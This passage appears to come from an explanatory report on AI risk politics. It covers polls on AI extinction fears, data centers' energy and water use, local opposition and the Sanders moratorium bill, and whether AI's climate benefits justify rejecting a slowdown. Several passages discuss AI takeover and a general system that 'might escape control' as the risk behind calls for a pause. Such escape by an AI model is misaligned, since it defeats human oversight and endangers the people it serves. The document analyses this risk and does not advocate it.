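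Alternatively, many of the 27% may not have quite meant what they said. A voter who has never thought about extinction may answer "likely" because AI seems worrying in general. YouGov's polls have shown that merely naming a danger makes people report more concern about human extinction.

Jain and a colleague prefer a third explanation, distance. They argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans.

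Distance can't be the whole explanation, because some of the harms people fear from AI are close. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans had that fear in early June. Yet only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI in their top two issues in the same weeks, though some of those voters may have chosen "jobs" or "the economy" with AI in mind.

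A pollster could separate these explanations by asking a few more questions of the voters who say that extinction is likely.

| Explanation | Question | Answer that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | How likely is extinction if governments strictly limit AI? | Just as likely as without limits |
| Disbelief | What is the chance, as a percentage? | A low number, or a very different one a week later |
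| Distance | When would it happen? | Not for decades |
| Only two choices | Which issues come third, fourth and fifth? | AI is often among them |

Pollsters could also ask voters who say AI will probably end humanity why it isn't one of their top issues. Slingshot Strategies has used a method that would suit this question. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the firm had 1,087 adults record spoken answers to open-ended questions about AI, then sorted the recordings by theme.

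The answer matters to campaigners because each explanation requires a different message. Fatalists need evidence that a remedy would work, and more frightening descriptions might make them more fatalistic. People who answered carelessly need to hear the argument itself. People who think the danger is remote need to hear about things that have already happened, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which moved conservatives in focus groups more than the company chiefs' warnings did.

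### Deadlines

Climate campaigners have sometimes misstated deadlines. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Many campaigners shortened this to "12 years to save the planet". But the 2030 date applied only to the 1.5°C target, and the report did not suggest that the planet would be beyond saving in 2031. Opponents exploit such mistakes. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, blames scientists' "false predictions" for public fatigue with climate change. That is an opponent's assertion, but misread deadlines make it easier to believe.

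AI forecasts have nearer dates and a more definite outcome than climate forecasts, so the public will soon be able to judge some of them. If people are still alive in 2031, many will conclude that Coxon was wrong, even though "could kill us all" is compatible with survival. How far they should change their minds depends on how high a probability the warning gave. Suppose a listener thinks that an expert who puts the risk this decade at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at zero are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, the listener should still give the expert a 44% chance of being right (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If the expert had put the risk at 95%, that chance would fall to about 5%. Campaigners who expect to be alive in 2031 therefore have a selfish reason to state probabilities and not round them up to certainty.

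Climate scientists could also gain credibility as the world warmed roughly as they had predicted. No one would survive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, so people who warn about AI can build a record only on intermediate forecasts, such as the prediction that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. If that forecast proves correct, their other warnings deserve more attention, and if it doesn't, they should say so before their opponents do.

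### Whose despair matters

Much of the climate evidence concerns what individuals do. Campaigners have long wanted people to plant trees, eat less meat and calculate their carbon footprints, but a later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that giving people feedback on their footprints did not change their behaviour. AI risk has hardly any equivalent to these activities because a few companies and governments make the decisions, so someone who feels personally unable to stop an AI takeover is right.

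The drop in tree planting is therefore less relevant to AI than the results for sharing and policy support. An AI campaigner might accept a frightening message that discourages private effort if it gets people talking and doesn't lower average support for regulation. But political pressure takes effort too, and a voter who shares a post may never call a senator. The loss of support among doubters is a bigger worry for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners. Participants in the 63-country experiment already believed strongly in climate change, averaging 86 out of 100. Most of the public does not think extinction from AI is likely, so a larger part of the AI campaigners' audience may react as the climate doubters did.

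Despair does the most damage among the people who make the decisions. A driver who gives up on the climate adds a few tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but a chief executive who believes somebody will build dangerous AI anyway has an excuse to build it first, and engineers who agree have less reason to object.

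## Why do most people connect AI with climate through data centers?

People who hear "AI" and "climate" together will probably think of data centers before any analogy. Data centers are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, along with much of the rest of the internet. Three quarters of Americans had heard of them by January 2026. A campaigner who says that losing control of AI would be like climate change may therefore leave some listeners thinking about electricity, which makes the comparison less clear even if nobody disagrees with it.

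### The footprint in numbers

AI's footprint is the electricity and water it uses and the carbon dioxide emissions it causes. Most estimates cover all data centers, because companies rarely publish how much of their power goes to AI. The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, gives electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh would supply roughly 100,000 homes for a year.

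| Measure | Amount | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centers, 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.5% of the world's electricity |
| Electricity, all data centers, 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | About 3% |
| Electricity, American data centers, 2024 | 183 TWh | A little over 4% of US electricity |
| Electricity, American data centers, 2030 (projected) | 426 TWh | More than double the 2024 figure |
| Emissions, all data centers, 2035 (projected) | 350 million tonnes | About 2% of emissions from electricity |
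| Emissions, AI only, 2025 | 33–80 million tonnes | At most 0.2% of the world's carbon dioxide |
| Water, AI only, 2025 | 313–765 billion liters | At most 0.02% of the fresh water people withdraw |

The American figures come from the agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The AI-only estimates come from a 2025 paper by Alex de Vries-Gao, and their ranges are wide because companies disclose little.

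The IEA's growth figures give an upper limit on AI's share of data center electricity. Data centers built mainly for AI used 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, so a third of their 2025 use was new. All data centers together added only about 70 TWh. Unless the other data centers cut back, the AI-focused ones can't have used more than about 210 TWh, which is less than half of the data center total and under 0.7% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030.

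AI looks like a bigger energy problem from the United States than from most other places. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings drove most of the growth in worldwide electricity demand, while data centers contributed less than a tenth. In the United States, data centers contributed half of the growth, according to *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use*.

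The emissions could also last for decades, because developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are installing their own gas turbines, and a gas plant can run that long. This is another case of lock-in. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. But many of the planned data centers will never be built. McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, cites an estimate that grid connection requests outnumber the data centers that will be built by five or ten to one, partly because a developer may apply in several places for a single project.

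### One query and the total

In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops, and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. The water figure excludes what power plants use, which could make it several times larger. A popular claim that a chatbot uses a half-liter bottle of water to write a short email would require it to be nearly 2,000 times larger. Five thousand of these prompts use about as much electricity as an average American home uses in an hour. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now.

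AI's total energy use is not trivial, even though a simple text answer takes little energy. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, but AI-focused data centers still used 50% more energy in 2025 than in 2024, because more people are using AI and giving it heavier work. Generating video or running an agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. At a thousand times Google's median, a programmer who set agents 50 tasks a day would use 12 kilowatt-hours a day, about 40% of what an average American home uses.

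### Local strain

Data centers use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but that small share doesn't reassure people who live next to a very large one. According to the IEA, a big AI site can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. Data centers already use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity and more than a fifth of Ireland's.

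Whether data centers raise other people's bills depends on the local grid. A large, steady customer can lower everyone's price where power is plentiful, because it helps pay for existing plants. But where supply is tight, the grid needs new plants and lines, and regulators decide who pays for them. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people from Illinois to the East Coast, calculated that data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough capacity for 2025–26.

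The real increases in electricity costs are large enough that there is no need to exaggerate them. *The AI Boom Is a Climate Bust*, a Covering Climate Now newsletter for journalists, reported that household bills near data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years. But that figure came from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices in the worst-affected places, and wholesale power is only part of a household bill.

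Some people also overstate data centers' water use, and others understate it. The newsletter says that a data center can use 300,000 gallons a day. Some do, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centers together used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, or roughly 12,000 gallons a day for each of the country's 4,000 or so data centers. American golf courses use about 550 billion gallons a year. But defenders of the industry who count only cooling leave out most of the water. The laboratory estimated that power plants used 211 billion gallons to supply the data centers with electricity, twelve times as much as cooling did. National totals also can't settle a local dispute. McKibben mentions one planned data center in Pennsylvania that would take 40% of a town's spare water.

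### What the polls show

In a 2025 poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago and AP-NORC, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 41% were at least very concerned. The poll also covered several industries known for their emissions, and AI ranked ahead of meat production and air travel. Concern doesn't follow emissions, since airlines emit over ten times as much carbon dioxide as de Vries-Gao's highest estimate for AI. Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans by 13 points, the smallest party gap for any industry in the poll. Concern had grown when the same pollsters returned to the subject a year later, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

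Views on this still differ by party. In a January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment. Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues reported that much of that gap came from liberal Democrats, 66% of whom thought so, compared with 38% of other Democrats. The difference by age was larger, with 54% of adults under 30 giving that answer, compared with 26% of those 65 and older.

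Opinion has since moved quickly. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found voters evenly divided in December 2025, with 36% in favor of a local data center and 32% against. The table shows how answers changed when pollsters repeated their questions. Its figures come from Pew's summer survey (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*), polls by the climate news site Heatmap (Meyer, 2026, *The Backlash to the Boom*), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*).

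| Opinion of data centers | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% (July–August 2026) | Kennedy |
| Mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% (January 2026) | 50% (July–August 2026) | Kennedy |
| Mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% (January 2026) | 49% (July–August 2026) | Kennedy |
| Have helped push up electricity prices | 28% (August 2025) | 53% (May 2026) | Meyer |
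| Oppose new ones in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Estimates of local opposition to data centers range from 50% to 75%, depending on whom pollsters ask and how. A Politico poll published in October found 50% when it asked about a site within three miles, while 75% comes from an August Heatmap poll described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did.

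Views of AI itself barely changed over the same period. In Annenberg's surveys, 42% of respondents in the spring and 39% in the summer expected AI to harm the country, a difference within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than nonusers to expect this harm (29% compared with 54%), but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% compared with 64%).

### Why data centers come to mind first

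People can object to a data center in person because it has a specific location and the planning commission holds a public meeting on it. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to such a meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents and usually draws three people to its planning meetings. More than a hundred spoke against a billion-dollar data center, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. The developer later withdrew. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes both this meeting and the largest AI safety protest in American history up to then, which drew about 200 people in San Francisco the following March.

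Monthly power bills also remind people of data centers. People may not know how much of an increase comes from data centers, and in 2026 the war with Iran was also raising energy prices, but it is still much easier to connect a bill with a building down the road than with a warning about superintelligence.

Part of the reason is that the owners of data centers are famous. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) quotes a campaigner who says nobody can name the chief executive of Exxon Mobil, while the heads of the technology companies are "actual villains to a lot of people".

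Climate organizations were also prepared to fight data centers because they knew how to challenge a permit, question a utility's forecast and fill a public hearing. By 2026 they badly needed a cause that was winning. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, had closed on the last day of 2025. Its campaigns director, Saul Levin, now fights data centers and runs a group chat for opponents, according to *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026). In June, Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced a joint demand whose backers included Third Act, the climate group for older Americans that McKibben founded.

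### Bills or climate?

For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), by the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, Blue Rose Research showed people pairs of concerns about data centers and asked them to pick the worse one. People chose higher utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included it. They chose air pollution from fossil fuels in 51% of its pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Conservatives picked utility costs slightly more often than liberals did, 67% to 62%.

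The published list of concerns doesn't include climate change. Its pollution item was about the health of families living nearby, which campaigners usually find easier to argue than climate change. So the test shows that an argument about bills does better than one about local pollution, but it doesn't show how badly a plain climate argument would do.

The second study, Climate Power's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), found that voters opposed a local data center by nine points but supported one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy. Some of that difference reflects concern about cost rather than the climate. The share who expected a local data center to help their utility bills or not affect them rose from 35% to 53% when the power was clean, and the strongest argument for clean power was that it is cheaper, faster to build and better for consumers.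 Climate Power has a stake in these findings because it wants more wind and solar. Opposition has also hardened since the April fieldwork.

The clean-energy result is a warning for people worried about AI takeover. If solar panels turn opponents of data centers into supporters, those people were never objecting to the AI training inside. Using solar power instead of gas to train a model doesn't make the model less dangerous.

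### From planning meetings to Congress

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to building AI data centers. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's office, 2026), the halt would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains, and that AI did not raise utility prices or damage the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, so that companies could not avoid the halt by building there.

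The announcement says the purpose is "to ensure the safety of humanity", and Sanders means this fairly literally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had posted a video of experts discussing how AI could cause human extinction. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) endorsed the bill for the sake of both "local communities and humanity".

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A forecaster quoted in Understanding AI gave the bill a "less than zero" chance. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but most have not backed a national halt, and Trump strongly supports data centers.

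More than 530 counties and towns have gone further and restricted or banned data centers, and New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Trump ally, paused new grid approvals until an audit is complete and told companies to pay for their own infrastructure. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that an industry group, Build American AI, responded by presenting his approach as a model, so the industry can evidently accept rules about who pays for infrastructure.

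On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings for a project that had reportedly already collapsed. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which tracked all 47 measures, argues that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. That fits the Annenberg result that people had turned against data centers without changing their minds about AI.

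Both parties are still competing to look tough on data centers. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that a Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin attacked his Democratic opponent for wanting to make the state an AI hub. But a party gap may be opening. In a July poll, 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center near their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters (Washington Examiner, *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*). The campaigner cited by Teirstein and Yoder is reminded of fracking, which forces gas out of rock with pressurized water. Many Republicans opposed it locally at first. Then industry lobbyists and Republican politicians recast the opposition as an environmentalist plot against jobs, and fracking became a party issue.

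### Uneasy allies

Data center opponents and people who worry about AI takeover both want companies to slow down, and a few people belong to both groups. Some residents at planning meetings talk about where AI is heading as well as about noise and water. The groups also have complementary strengths, since data center opponents can draw large crowds and people worried about takeover have a reason to keep campaigning after the local utility has settled who pays for the power lines.

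Working together has been awkward so far. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, went to a London protest in February that an AI safety group had organized with a left-leaning one, and afterward complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk also alienated some people on the labor left, who think the industry exaggerates what its products can do. In a North Carolina Democratic primary, Sanders and a political committee led by an AI safety advocate backed opposing candidates.

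Water use is the reason data center opponents cite most often in press coverage, but many AI safety advocates consider the claims about it greatly exaggerated. If a safety campaigner pleases an ally by repeating the claim that writing an email with AI uses half a liter of water, anyone who looks it up may then doubt the campaigner's claims about AI takeover, which are much harder to check. The campaigner could instead say that the ally is worried about bills, that the campaigner is worried about losing control of AI, and that a pause would suit both.

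### Does the footprint crowd out talk of catastrophe?

The polls give little sign that anger about data centers is crowding out broader worry about AI. If it were, that worry should have fallen in 2026 as the anger grew. Annenberg found broader worry steady through July, and YouGov found concern about AI ending humanity higher in September than in 2023. Some crowding out could still have occurred if other news was making people more worried at the same time.

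Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms. Nobody seems to have tested the reverse, whether reading about AI's electricity and water use makes people less interested in AI takeover, though the experiment would be cheap to run.

There is better evidence that the footprint can replace the danger when other people pass the message on. Covering Climate Now's article opens with Sam Altman's old remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. But it describes the Sanders bill as a six-month pause to study effects on the environment, labor and surveillance. The bill has no six-month limit, and the article omits its first condition, that AI be safe. Someone who learned about the bill from this article would think it was mainly an environmental measure. One article can't show how common this is, but climate reporters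 cover data centers constantly, and their expertise is the environment.

The Annenberg result is also evidence that local fights won't turn people into AI safety campaigners. Opposition to data centers rose 12 points in four months, while support for more regulation of AI stayed at 68%. That level was already high, so the opponents may already have supported regulation, but few people seem to have learned anything new about AI from a fight over a local site.

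### Could it slow AI down?

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing power, and a company that can't build data centers will eventually run short. Local opposition to data centers therefore has a practical power that petitions lack. Teirstein and Yoder report that at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026. For comparison, four technology companies planned to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure over the whole year. VandeHei and Allen describe the industry's nightmare, in which voters block construction, models improve more slowly and investors lose confidence.

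Counts of blocked projects overstate the effect, though. If developers file five or ten applications for every data center they build, many of the defeated projects were duplicates or long shots. Some developers try again elsewhere. One gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. Companies also build abroad, as OpenAI is doing with a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates. No one has yet identified a frontier model that was delayed because a town rejected a data center.

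A real shortage of computing power might not slow the most dangerous work much either. Only about half of OpenAI's computing power served users in 2025, so a company short of chips could ration its chatbot and keep training models. It might cut cheap subscriptions and free video generators first.

The bigger weakness is that companies can buy off most of the opposition without making AI safer. In Climate Power's April survey, 76% of voters wanted data centers to pay the full cost of their energy and grid connections. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend can afford that, and some have started paying. In August, Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and firefighters in places where it builds. Once a town gets lower bills, a solar farm and a new fire engine, its demands are met and the company can build its data center.

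The Sanders bill is meant to prevent this by making safety one of the conditions for restarting construction. For people worried about takeover, this is the most promising way to use concern about the footprint, because it would draw on a large, angry movement to get rules that their own small one could not win alone. But the bill would leave existing data centers running, so companies could keep training models in them while Congress debated what "safe" means.

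## Does the promise that AI will solve climate change answer calls to slow it down?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would harm the climate. They claim that AI will speed up clean energy and climate science, so slowing it would postpone those gains and let more carbon dioxide build up in the air. This argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a slowdown would hold back the same AI that helps the climate.

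### Who makes the argument

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace, along with founding a space colony and discovering all of physics. He also called for far more chips and energy for AI.

A few weeks later, Eric Schmidt said more bluntly that he expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway "because we are not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies building AI. Schmidt was talking about AI's electricity use, not warnings of an AI takeover, but his reasoning would count against any limit on AI.

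Brandt and Lesser (2023), executives at Google and the Boston Consulting Group, made an earlier, milder version of this promise in Fortune. They wrote that policies to enable AI might be among the "most impactful climate actions we can take today".

The argument that AI will solve climate change returned in autumn 2026, along with new calls to slow AI down. In Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an investor urged the climate technology industry to stop worrying and "love the robots". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested to the journalist Ezra Klein that AI might solve the climate crisis. Noah Gordon replied in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) that AI would have to be under public control to do so, because better technology may not change politics quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe.

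### How much carbon could AI save?

According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. These include satellite systems that spot methane leaks, controls that save about 10% of a building's heating and cooling energy, and route planning that makes vehicles 5–10% more efficient. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reported that the cut would equal about 5% of energy-related emissions. The IEA judged this far larger than the emissions from data centers, but "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

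The IEA's figure could be too low because it leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might bring. But the IEA also assumed that companies would adopt these applications widely, and it saw "currently no momentum" that could ensure this. Without better access to data, more digital skills and suitable rules, the savings could be marginal. Rebound effects could also cancel some of them, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from trains.

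*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors.

| Sector | What AI is supposed to do | Saving in 2035, in billions of tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecast and manage grids so that solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make alternatives tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap | 0.9–3.0 |
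| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourage shared rides, find cheaper batteries and choose good sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues rated each clean technology on its affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, with and without help from AI. They converted the ratings into market shares using the S-shaped curves that earlier technologies followed. The result therefore depends heavily on their judgement of how far AI would improve each rating. More than half of the upper estimate comes from alternative proteins, whose market share would have to reach 27–50% by 2035 instead of 8–14%. The researchers did not count rebound effects, and their data are not public.

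Companies have often quoted a third estimate, that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces it to a 2021 BCG report that cited only the firm's experience with clients to support the figure. Savings at a few firms that hired consultants are a poor guide to global emissions. According to *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), Google was still using the figure in a policy document for the European Union in April 2025.

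Joshi, an energy analyst, examined 154 statements that AI would benefit the climate. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Stand.earth, called 74% of the claims "unproven". That seems to count every claim without an academic citation, which is harsh because a company's own report can be accurate. Joshi also describes Stern's result as a 36% reduction in global emissions, but the result was that AI would close 36% of the gap between the expected emissions path and an ambitious one in the three sectors.

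### A richer world may burn more fuel

Estimates of avoided emissions usually leave out economic growth. If AI makes people richer, they will buy more and use more energy. In its 2026 update, the IEA estimated that AI could save 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use in 2035 if the barriers to adoption fell, but that AI-driven growth could raise energy demand by 1–4%. The two effects might roughly cancel out.

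In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. They assumed that AI applications would cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, about midway between the IEA's estimate and Stern's. In the model, AI still made the world warmer when climate policy was weak.

| AI's effect on the economy | Growth in income per person in 2100 | Emissions in 2100, in billions of tonnes | Extra warming by 2100 |
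|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boost | 1.8% | 61.8 | – |
| Similar to earlier information technology | 2.1% | 76.2 | 0.1°C |
| Similar to an industrial revolution | 4.1% | 111.1 | 0.8°C |

To offset the extra emissions, AI applications would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity by around 28% in the milder case and 90% in the more severe one.

The model can't really test what Altman and Schmidt hope for, because it assumes that the savings from AI applications approach a ceiling and that other improvements in carbon intensity follow a path fixed in advance. An AI system that made clean power far cheaper than gas would break those assumptions. Ye and colleagues find that with weak policy, climate costs cancel a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains, but with the best carbon tax they cancel less than 4%. Since the gains exceed the climate costs in both cases, the results support taxing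 carbon but don't give a reason to stop AI.

### What AI does in climate science

In *The Algorithmic Planet*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Michalak and Platt (2026) explain why AI helps with some climate problems and not others. It works best where it has many past examples to learn from and its answers can be checked quickly. Grid operators find out within hours whether a wind power forecast was right, so AI forecasts improve quickly. The same is largely true of flood and wildfire warnings, although extreme events are rare and provide fewer examples.

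Contrails, the white trails behind aircraft, are another good case. They cause about a third of aviation's warming. Only about 5% of the distance aircraft fly produces lasting contrails, and 15% of that distance produces 80% of the contrail warming. Airlines could therefore avoid most of this warming by rerouting less than 1% of the distance they fly, often with a small change of altitude. An AI system can learn where contrails form because satellites photograph them. Learning which ones warm the planet most is much harder, because nobody can observe the same sky without the plane.

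AI is weakest at projecting the climate decades ahead. It learns from the past, and a warmer world will behave in ways that the records don't contain. A collapsing ice sheet, for example, appears nowhere in the satellite data. In *AI/ML climate magic?*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, rasmus (2026) makes a similar point about downscaling, which turns coarse global projections into local ones. AI's success at forecasting tomorrow's weather, which resembles weather already on record, has encouraged people to use it for downscaling too, but the climate of 2080 may have no such precedent. He wants AI to complement the older statistical methods, and fears that administrators will replace those methods with AI to save money.

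Researchers can avoid some of this problem by keeping the physics in their climate models. A reader of the post cited a NASA team that used machine learning only to tune a conventional climate model, which then matched satellite observations better. But even a perfect projection would not cut emissions, and governments have known enough for decades to start cutting them.

### What would a two-year delay cost?

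Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3 billion tonnes a year, and that a slowdown would delay the entire cut by two years. The world would emit an extra 6 billion tonnes. At about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, this would add about 0.003°C.

| Yearly saving postponed, in billions of tonnes | Extra emissions from a two-year delay | Extra warming |
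|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (IEA) | 2.8 | 0.001°C |
| 3 (midway) | 6 | 0.003°C |
| 5.4 (Stern's upper estimate) | 10.8 | 0.005°C |
| 40 (all present emissions) | 80 | 0.036°C |

The table treats every tonne as carbon dioxide, although some of Stern's savings are methane from cattle.

The last row shows the case where AI would end all emissions. Even then, the extra warming from a delay would be a small harm to accept if the delay really helped avoid an AI catastrophe.

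Supporters of fast AI could object that progress compounds, because each discovery makes the next one easier. Compounding makes delay more harmful, but less so than one might expect. Suppose the emissions AI prevents each year would grow from 3 billion tonnes to 20 billion. If a slowdown pushed this growth back by two years, then by the time AI would have reached 20 billion, the world would have lost the last two years of savings, which is at most 40 billion tonnes, or 0.018°C of extra warming.

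A delay could do more harm if it did more than move everything back by two years. Utilities might build gas plants they would otherwise have skipped. If 100 gigawatts of them ran half the time for 40 years, they would emit about 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the delay itself adds in the 3-billion-tonne example. A "two-year" pause might also last ten years, because governments find rules easier to keep than to lift. And AI might eventually help remove carbon dioxide from the air, in which case the world would have more to gain from it than reaching zero emissions.

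The bigger omission is AI's possible benefits outside climate. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. About 10 million people a year die of cancer. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing that by two years would mean two million more deaths. This is a much better argument against delay than a climate effect of 0.003°C. But those deaths have to be weighed against the danger from AI, because cutting the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. It is uncertain whether a two-year delay would cut the risk by even that much.

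### Which AI saves the carbon?

A slowdown would not postpone most of the climate benefits in the published estimates, though the calculation so far has assumed it would postpone all of them. The IEA counted applications that already exist, and Stern and colleagues considered AI "in its current format and applications". Those tools would keep running during a pause in training more powerful models. Stern's protein and battery savings do require new discoveries, but specialized systems might make them. For example, Stern and colleagues expect help with proteins from AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts protein structures.

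David Rolnick, a computer scientist who helped found the non-profit Climate Change AI, has complained that the industry treats the two kinds of AI as one. Joshi quotes him saying that the AI that helps the climate generally differs from the AI that uses a lot of energy, such as ChatGPT, and that "we can have the former without the latter". Joshi's own search supports him, finding that most of the claimed benefits came from older, narrower kinds of AI and that no consumer chatbot or image generator had produced a substantial, verified cut in emissions.

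Whether a slowdown would hold back climate work depends on how it is worded. A cap on the largest training runs would not affect a program that forecasts wind or finds methane leaks. The national halt to data centers that Bernie Sanders has proposed could slow work on both the largest models and these climate programs. But climate research needs little computing power. Michalak and Platt calculate that if 100,000 atmospheric scientists each made 10,000 chatbot queries a week, the queries would use as much electricity as 1,200 American homes.

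More powerful models would not remove the main obstacles to using AI for the climate. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity use. When the consultancy Systemiq announced Stern's study, it also warned that companies may have only weak commercial reasons to apply AI to these problems unless governments intervene. A government that wanted the climate benefits could pay for smart meters and training while also slowing down frontier developers.

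### What if general systems speed up everything?

Rolnick's distinction may not last. A general system that could do the work of good scientists might speed up research on batteries, fusion, cement and crops at once, and no existing estimate includes that. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA finding that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 depend on technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Getting those to market sooner could matter far more than saving 10% on air conditioning.

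Language models can already do some of this work. Michalak and Platt describe a system that writes expert-level scientific software, scores each version and searches for improvements. They expect that by 2036 AI systems will build climate models that fit observations and obey physical laws. Another language model could then read the code and suggest why a climate model behaves as it does, which might make AI less of a black box. Platt works for Google, and Michalak is a visiting researcher there, but their reasoning doesn't depend on any particular company.

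The promise that AI will solve climate change is a good reason to want advanced AI eventually, but a weaker reason to refuse a delay. A new battery found in 2028 would still need factories, mines, permits and buyers, and an AI system can speed up only some of those. Solar power is already cheap, and in many places the obstacle is local opposition to new power lines. Schmidt himself said the world would miss its climate goals because it is badly organized, a problem that better research doesn't directly address. Faster research would also help fossil fuel producers, since oil companies already use AI to find and extract more oil.

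The reply also makes the safety problem harder to set aside. A system that sped up every kind of research would speed up research on biological weapons and on AI itself, and those abilities are what lead people to ask for a slowdown. A general system that might transform clean energy might also escape control, whereas a specialized grid forecaster poses almost no risk of takeover but offers only a modest benefit. Anyone who defends the general system on climate grounds has to argue separately that developers can build it safely.

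### Promises as a reason to relax

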